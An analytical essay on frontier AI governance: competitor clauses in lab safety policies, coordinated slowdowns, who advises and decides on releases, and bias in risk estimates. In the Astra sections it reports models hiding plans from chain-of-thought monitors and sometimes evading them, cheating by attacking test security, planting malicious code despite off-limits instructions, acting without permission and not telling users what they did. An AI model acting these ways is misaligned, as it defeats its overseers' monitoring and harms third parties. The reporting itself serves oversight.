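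Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result none wants. It argued that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

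The old commitment was weaker than it sounded because the policy had included an escape clause from the start, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. At first the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended the clause to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

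In February, Anthropic mainly changed what it promises by default. It used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if its rivals did less. Now it promises a more modest set whatever its rivals do, and stronger ones only if they match it or if it has a clear lead. It kept all its existing protections, but security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model weights is now only a recommendation to the whole industry.

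Version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
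| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that probably include automated research. Neither promise to delay covers a less capable model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or the case that Anthropic gives as its reason for the change, in which a careless rival is close behind. The second promise requires evidence about every competitor, so one secretive competitor would be enough to prevent it from applying, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack information. Since April, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it would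 "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high but goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is lower, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the lower marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

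These duties make the argument harder to use, since Anthropic would have to publish its view that the industry's risk is high. The duty to report on advocacy is especially sensible, because a company that says it can't pause unless its rivals do should be asking governments to make them pause too. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own reasoning required. The weakness of these duties is that the policy doesn't define "high", and Anthropic decides when the word applies. In February it rated all its main risks "low" or "very low", so the duties would not have applied.

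Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to see it more favorably. In their view, a company that couldn't implement adequate safeguards had three options under the old policy or a revised one. It could pause and fall behind; invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't; or drop the commitment and explain why, which they preferred. They still thought something was lost, because a pause would have shown everyone that Anthropic considered the danger serious, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports in return.

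### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

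The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is much vaguer. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that Google may not adopt them if other developers don't adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify how many developers would have to fall short, or require an announcement.

Of the three companies' clauses, OpenAI's is the easiest to check because it depends on something a rival has already done, whereas Anthropic's main argument depends on what rivals would do if it paused. But OpenAI's conditions restrain it less than they seem to. Suppose a rival's filter stops 30% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stops 90%. If attackers can switch freely, they already use the rival's model, so OpenAI could weaken its filter to stop only 35% without adding much risk, and its filter would still be the better one. A third company could then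 cite both to justify weakening its own. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, and it may change the clause when it does.

### Whether a lone pause makes the world safer

The defence of Anthropic's position is that if a careful company pauses, a careless one may take the lead. Suppose two companies are racing to build a very powerful system, and the risk of catastrophe depends on which builds it first. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

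| What happens | Chance that the careful company is first | Risk if it is first | Risk if its rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 60% | 2% | 6% | 3.6% |
| The careful company pauses for six months | 20% | 1% | 6% | 5.0% |
| The careful company pauses for six weeks | 55% | 1.5% | 6% | 3.5% |
| The careful company pauses for six months, and its example makes the rival more careful | 20% | 1% | 4% | 3.4% |
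| Both pause for six months | 60% | 1% | 3% | 1.8% |

A long pause by the careful company alone raises the overall risk, even though it halves the risk from that company's own system. So the defence can be valid, but it fails if the pause is short enough for the company to keep most of its lead, or if the rival even partly follows its example.

It also assumes that the company is more careful than its rival. If both start with a risk of 6%, and a six-month pause halves the company's own risk, the total falls from 6% to 5.4%. Every developer can believe it is the careful one, and some must be wrong.

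The main criticism is that a company can always make this argument. A company that is ahead can say that less careful rivals are catching up, one that is level with its rivals can say that its release will change nothing, and one that is behind can say that the danger already exists. The argument is hard to disprove because nobody can see what would have happened if the company had held back.

Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis also makes a questionable assumption. It refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", as though nothing Anthropic does could change them. Yet Anthropic's own strategy depends on being able to change them. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure makes others adopt them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's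 practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices.

A bad example can presumably make rivals less careful, just as a good one can make them more careful, so an estimate of marginal risk should include the effect of a release on what rivals do next. Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have the most influence on safety, but that this also encourages the others to build more powerful systems faster. In the table, if the careful company's speed made its rival hurry and raised the rival's risk from 6% to 9%, the total risk with nobody pausing would be 4.8%, almost as high as with a six-month pause.

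### Evidence that would settle the argument

Companies could find out much more about substitution than they do now. A company that tests how much its model helps novices can run the same tests on rivals' released models, including those with published weights. If the rivals' models are much worse at the hardest step of an attack, attackers can't simply switch to them. Companies could also compare records of banned accounts. Suppose 30 of 100 people blocked by one company try a rival's model, and 10 of those get the help they wanted. Then *s* is about 10%, and the marginal risk is nine-tenths of the company's own risk. Most blocked people are probably not determined attackers, though, and determined attackers are more likely to keep looking, so the company should count them separately if it can.

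A company considering a pause needs to estimate how much of its lead it would lose for each week it waits. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September and Anthropic's delay of its next training run are small natural experiments that could help measure this loss. Researchers could compare the dates on which each company's models reach the same test score before and after a pause. A company that stops training for six weeks may fall behind by less than six weeks, because its staff can continue with other research. Amodei's estimate that a few months often separate the leading American companies suggests that a leader could wait a few weeks and stay ahead, but perhaps not six months.

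A company's influence on its rivals by example is harder to measure, and the evidence so far comes mostly from measures that cost little money. Other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but governments were also asking for them. Anthropic's expensive measures are a better test. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. If rivals with similar models also delay releases, that would be good evidence that a company can influence others by acting alone. If they use the time to win Anthropic's customers, that would weaken the case for pausing alone.

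A company can also make its argument easier to disprove. Before it releases a model because of its rivals, it could write down a forecast, such as an 80% chance that a competitor will release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards within three months. Outsiders could check the forecast three months later and track the company's accuracy over many releases. If competitors' models usually arrive later or with better safeguards than the company predicted, its next appeal to competition deserves less weight.

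### The calls for coordinated pacing

In the example of the two companies, the risk is lowest when both pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the leaders of American AI companies increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that slowing down alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead even though both would prefer that neither did.

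Anthropic's conditional promises suit a different situation, an assurance game, in which each company would rather hold back with the others than go ahead alone, but doesn't want to hold back alone. If that describes AI companies, they mainly need a reliable way to see what the others are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to enforce the agreement, because a company that knew its rivals were holding back would take the chance to overtake them.

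On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed in September with a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous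 could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Besides helping with Anthropic's own safety, evaluators inside each company could find out whether its rivals are careful. Without that knowledge, a promise to match careful rivals is of little use. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Mowshowitz wrote after Amodei's second essay that the companies were letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee could see, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company could therefore hide the relevant work from evaluators, which makes them less useful for checking on rivals.

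Elon Musk also supported the call to slow down, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against attackers who switch between public models, but it would not reduce the risk of accidents during training or internal use, where rivals' risks add almost in full to the total.

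Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might also prevent companies from coordinating a pause. It generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and a court might treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement even if the companies' motive was safety. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

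That support did not come in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. It had some grounds for this, since Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

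American companies might be able to slow frontier development without China's agreement if foreign developers depend on American progress. In *America First*, mtslive calls it plausible but speculative that a slowdown in the United States would also slow open models elsewhere. If it would, a pause by all the leading American companies would shorten their lead by less than the length of the pause.

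Critics also object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei lists it as an advantage that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserves every company's position benefits the leader most. It could still make the world safer, but the leader's stake in it is a good reason for a government, rather than the leading companies, to set the terms.

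Anthropic has taken some further steps alone. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. It will also extend its training delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still reject one if every developer, including those in China, took part. If he would, better coordination won't change his answer, and the disagreement is about the benefits and dangers of AI itself.

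## What advisers owe decision-makers, and who has the last word

A chief executive deciding whether to release a model rarely estimates the risk herself. Assessors do that, and she can weigh only what they tell her. If they leave out a colleague's objection or an option she hadn't thought of, she may make a bad decision even if their estimate is accurate.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

American regulators had this problem with chemicals. By the early 1980s, critics were accusing agencies of adjusting their estimates of a substance's cancer risk to suit the policy they wanted, and Congress asked for a study. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguished risk assessment, which uses evidence to estimate what harm something may do and how likely that is, from risk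 management, the choice of what to do about it. That choice also depends on costs, politics and what is technically possible.

The council recommended that agencies distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, both in their reasoning and in their documents, so that readers could tell scientific findings from policy choices. But it opposed moving assessment into a separate organization, because managers need to talk to assessors to interpret an estimate and compare their options. It also accepted that assessors can't avoid every policy judgement. For example, when mice develop tumours at high doses, somebody has to choose how to estimate the risk to people at low doses, and the evidence may support several methods. The council wanted agencies to write general guidelines for such choices instead of improvising in each case. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it has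 to decide whether an unclear test result should count as crossing a threshold.

*Understanding Risk* (1996) corrected the council's own earlier scheme. Agencies had come to treat the description of a risk as a summary that experts wrote at the end. The council thought this was too late, because by then the experts might have carefully answered the wrong question. It wanted decision-makers and the people affected by their decisions to help frame the question before the analysis began and to stay involved throughout.

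How a company defines severe harm can determine which deaths its risk assessors count. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which follows legal definitions, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a cyberattack closed a city's hospitals for a week and 200 patients died, it would count under the legal definition but not under the company's own. Hospital managers would presumably want assessors to count it, but a company that consults only AI and security experts won't hear from them.

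Executives who help frame the question can also narrow it, for instance by choosing a shorter period. A company can guard against this by settling the question in writing before anyone makes an estimate.

### What the memo should contain

A good memo gives a decision-maker enough information to disagree with it. The table shows what the invented company's assessors might write about the model that could help someone kill 10,000 people. The company's limit is still a mean risk of 1 in 50,000 a year.

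| Part of the memo | What the assessors write |
|---|---|
| Estimate and range | If the company releases the model with the extra filter, the added risk is 1 in 76,000 a year. We are 95% sure that it is below 1 in 20,000. |
| Conditions | The weights stay on the company's servers, and the filter stops three-quarters of attackers from getting help. |
| Weakest assumption | Somebody makes a serious attempt only once every 20 years. |
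| Dissenting estimate | One of the five of us expects an attempt every two years, which would make the risk 1 in 7,600. |
| Effect of each option | Release without the filter: 1 in 19,000. Release with it: 1 in 76,000. Release to vetted users only: 1 in 300,000. No release: no added risk, and $500 million a year in lost benefits. |
| What would change our advice | Tests showing that the filter stops fewer than 62% of attackers, or one serious attempt in the first year. |

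The dissenting estimate matters more than its place in the table suggests. On the majority's figure, the model is well within the limit. But if the chief executive thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the dissenter is right, the overall risk is

0.8 × (1/76,000) + 0.2 × (1/7,600) ≈ 1 in 27,000,

and the model fails. She would never have done this calculation if the assessors had settled their disagreement before writing to her.

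Advisers' objections often fail to reach the people who make the final decision. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching *Challenger* in temperatures below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Their managers reversed the recommendation the night before the launch, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the written recommendation or that the engineers still opposed the launch.

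In the last row of the memo, the assessors commit to changing their minds if the evidence warrants it. Without the filter the risk is 1 in 19,000, so the filter has to remove at least 62% of it to reach the limit, and the company can test within weeks whether it does. A serious attempt in the first year is about eight times as likely if the dissenter is right (39%) as if the majority is right (5%). If one occurs, a chief executive who had given the dissenter a one in five chance of being right should raise that to about two in three.

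The memo includes a row on options so that it doesn't evaluate only one plan. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the National Research Council recommended that assessors identify the available options before they begin, since otherwise they can spend years refining an estimate that doesn't help anyone choose.

OpenAI requires some of this from its staff. Before the company deploys a model with High or Critical capability, they must write a report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and evidence of how well those safeguards work. The report must also assess the remaining risk and note any limitations. The framework doesn't require dissenting estimates, although OpenAI promises in it to document the advisers' reasoning and to let employees request a summary. In May 2026 OpenAI added a useful requirement that its written justification for accepting a risk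 include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

### Advisers and deciders at three companies

OpenAI's advisers are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. It must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which slightly favours going ahead. Under the 1983 distinction between assessing risk and managing it, the group does the first and helps with the second, because judging whether safeguards are good enough means judging how much risk to accept.

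At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. He also appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without consulting the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversaw the policy, decided together whether a model had passed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer's duties included approving decisions to train and release models. The two had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release, but they didn't need the consent of either body. Anthropic set up the Trust to choose most of the company's directors, so the trustees had more influence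 over who sat on the board than over any particular model. The 2026 policy gives both bodies a veto in one situation, when Anthropic relies heavily on its low marginal risk to justify going ahead.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, councils of senior staff review and approve a response plan when a model's test results come close to a dangerous level of capability, but the power to approve a plan does not necessarily include the power to stop a release. These councils include the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

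| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board, with its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who write the reports, and reviewers inside and outside the company | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general powers |
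| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | The councils and the staff who report to them | The councils approve response plans; final authority over release is unclear | Unclear |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. With the help of seven outside experts, it gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The institute complained that outsiders cannot tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment against the wishes of the company's executives.

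### Advice or a veto

The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The argument for this is that the people who can ignore the group are also responsible for revenue and launch dates, and they face no consequences that outsiders can see for ignoring it. If the group could block a release, OpenAI's leaders would have to persuade the group to allow it.

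The objection is that an adviser with a veto becomes a decision-maker. Today the group can report a high risk and leave someone else to weigh it against delaying a product. With a veto, its members would be responsible for the delay. Colleagues would lobby them, and they might soften their findings to avoid a fight. Leaders might also examine the risks less carefully because they expected the group to catch any mistakes.

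A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these reactions. Suppose leaders acting alone would recognize and stop 60% of dangerous models, and the group, judging independently, would object to 70% of them.

| Arrangement | Share of dangerous models released |
|---|---|
| Advice only; leaders accept half the objections they wouldn't have raised themselves | 26% |
| Veto; everyone judges as before | 12% |
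| Veto; leaders become careless and stop only 30% themselves | 21% |
| Veto; pressure reduces the group's objections to 40% | 24% |
| Veto; leaders become careless and the group gives in to pressure | 42% |

A veto more than halves the number of dangerous releases if nobody changes their behaviour, but it does worse than advice alone if both reactions occur. The pressure on members could be strong at OpenAI, because the chief executive could replace an obstructive member within a year. Changing who appoints the group would therefore probably help more than giving the current group a veto.

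It might be better to let the group suspend a release but not forbid it. If the group objected and the chief executive still wanted to go ahead, the release would be delayed until the board's committee had heard both sides. The group could then concentrate on assessing the risk, and people who don't work for the chief executive would have the last word. OpenAI already has much of this arrangement. When Delaware's attorney general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the company's restructuring, the terms gave the Safety and Security Committee authority to halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company lacks a rule that automatically sends every overridden objection to the committee.

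Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the board of its nonprofit parent in September 2026. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he serves on the committee and attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. A day after joining, he wrote that there was "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He gave no probability and didn't define "acceptable".

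Christiano added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside. His appointment puts a worried expert among the people who can stop a release. But he is one member of a committee, and he arrived about a week after OpenAI released the most dangerous model it had ever classified.

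### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

That model was GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

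At this level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it had not yet done so, and it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls.

OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yet found the model to be Critical, and that the new controls met the standard the framework called for. Both answers are reasonable, but in each OpenAI is interpreting a rule that restrains it. A written opinion from the advisory group would therefore have been especially valuable, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the group.

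On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while staff did smaller runs to look for signs of misalignment. Sam Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), but he didn't explain how anyone had measured either pace.

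The same announcement gave some decisions to people far below the chief executive. If automated monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Giving these teams a veto is sensible because there is no time to prepare written advice and a mistaken pause does little harm.

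An incident a month later suggests that such a rule is hard to follow. When a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It isn't clear whether the alert was the kind that starts the 30-minute clock.

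OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

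### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In the post that classified Astra as Critical, OpenAI also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat, which was to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. The company at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to admit more people who defend computer systems.

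OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Much of the company's monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. The launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to reveal incriminating plans in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In the memo's terms, OpenAI had disclosed a weak assumption, and it deserves credit for doing so on the day of the launch.

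OpenAI disclosed another caveat later, when it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its detailed report on the model's tests, on 9 September. It explained how the cheating test related to the model's training, and warned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A decision-maker needs that warning before the release, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's leaders had received it by then.

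The British AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and reached a less favourable result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in a simulation, Astra planted malicious code in other people's software without permission in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs, Astra continued after being told the targets were off limits. The institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that Astra may have suspected the setting was simulated.

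OpenAI reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to stay within its authorized scope, but the institute found the opposite in its own scenarios. The tests were different, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other. A good memo would have presented both results together. OpenAI's launch summary doesn't mention the institute's findings, and it isn't public whether the advisory group or the chief executive saw them in time.

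### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorized scope and in telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

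The new version was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI would investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

This decision is better evidence of restraint than the precautionary launches of 2025 because, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so the company lost an improvement rather than its main product.

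The reasons for the decision also differ from those for classifying GPT-6 Astra as Critical. GPT-6.1 failed because of its behaviour, not because it had gained a dangerous new ability. The Preparedness Framework treats such behaviour mainly as evidence that the safeguards against a misaligned model are too weak. It sets no numerical limit for the behaviour, so "the bar" Jain mentioned was a standard that OpenAI had set somewhere else. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report of the decision didn't identify them. Unless outsiders know the tests and their pass marks, they can't check whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to its next model.

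### The advice that nobody outside has seen

OpenAI has published much more about what its models did than about who gave what advice. Its posts of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September don't mention the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the group recommended releasing GPT-6 Astra, whether its members agreed, or whether the leadership followed their advice. They also don't know whether the board's committee reviewed the decision, or whether Jain, the advisory group or Altman decided to shelve GPT-6.1. None of the four posts gives a probability of severe harm, compares releasing Astra with waiting another month, or names a finding that would lead the company to withdraw it.

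Some of this secrecy is justified. Details of how a model evades monitors could help an attacker, and advisers may write more frankly if they expect their words to stay private. But OpenAI could publish the group's recommendation and the number of dissenting members without revealing those details or what individual advisers wrote.

It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence for the group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says that the team still exists. This matters because an advisory group of busy senior staff depends on the people who run the tests and draft the reports.

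### Since October

In October, OpenAI parted with three safety researchers who had written to its board members and safety committees. They had urged the company to suspend development of models that would make AI systems harder to monitor, the weakness OpenAI had reported in GPT-6 Astra. The company denied that their departure was related to their concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, a Greek report based on CNBC's. Outsiders can't judge the reasons for the departures, but whatever they were, other staff may now hesitate to send the board a dissenting estimate. OpenAI therefore has more reason to make dissent a routine part of every memo.

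OpenAI has also built more tools for carrying out decisions. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work. Four days later it introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which is listed on its *Safety* page. A week after that, it signed agreements to let four outside organizations assess its work from within, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

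On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that the safety determinations it makes at each stage of a model's life "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The Preparedness Framework is firmer and makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. The looser wording may only mean that the group doesn't need to see every small decision made during training, but it could also mean that staff choose which decisions the group sees. OpenAI could remove the doubt by listing the determinations that must go to the group and publishing each year how often its leaders decided against the group's advice.

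## How a company's interests bend its estimates

Advisers can only weigh the estimates they receive, and the people who make those estimates usually work for the company that wants to launch. Some might deliberately skew a number. More often, honest people make a series of defensible choices, and the choices that suit the company meet less resistance.

### Bias without a lie

Leaving a scenario out of a risk estimate lowers the total. Anthropic doesn't include cyberattacks among the main threats in its Risk Reports. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone isn't catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with cyber risk anyway. Incidents in cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August.

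The choice of experts can matter as much. In the invented company's memo, a one-in-five chance that the dissenter was right pushed the risk over the company's limit. If the company had picked a fifth assessor who agreed with the other four, the model would have passed without any assessor changing her mind or hiding anything.

A report's summary can leave out caveats that appear in its body, and a busy executive may read only the summary. In the body of its February report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was still far from being able to automate all of the company's AI research, but that this was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests. The summary's description of the model's abilities included the first point but not the second. Anthropic also called the risk from automated research "low for the time being" in one passage and "very low" two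 pages later, without explaining the difference. The difference may not be meaningful, since Anthropic used "low" elsewhere as a general word for all its main risks.

Finally, someone chooses which version of an estimate to pass to their superiors. Suppose the invented company's assessors write that a risk is between 0.2% and 5%, with a best guess of 1%. Their team leader reports "about 1%", and her manager tells the chief executive that the risk is "low". Each summary is fair, but the chief executive never learns how wide the range was.

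Criticism may also arrive too late to change a draft. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review part of its August report, which The Next Web reported took the model 24 minutes. The model described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and wrote that, with more time, these two would have been worth addressing in more detail. It published the report with the review attached, so readers can see the objections, but the reassuring section is still the company's official assessment.

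### When to stop analysing

Assessors can always do more work on an uncertain estimate, so someone has to decide when to stop. If managers are more willing to stop after a low estimate than after a high one, they will approve dangerous models even if every analysis is unbiased.

Suppose a model's true risk is twice the company's limit, and each analysis errs by a typical factor of three. That means about two-thirds of estimates fall between a third of the true risk and three times the true risk. The errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. (These numbers are invented.) An analysis clears the model if its estimate is less than half the true risk. The chance of that is

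Φ(−ln 2 / ln 3) = Φ(−0.63) ≈ 26%,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations from its centre. If managers commission up to five independent analyses and stop at the first that clears the model, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.264)⁵ ≈ 78%.

| What the company does | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|
| One analysis, whatever the result | 26% |
| One analysis, repeated once if the result is above the limit | 46% |
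| Up to five analyses, stopping at the first result below the limit | 78% |
| Five analyses, averaged on the logarithmic scale | 8% |

The company in the last row does at least as much work as the company in the row above and is about a tenth as likely to approve the model.

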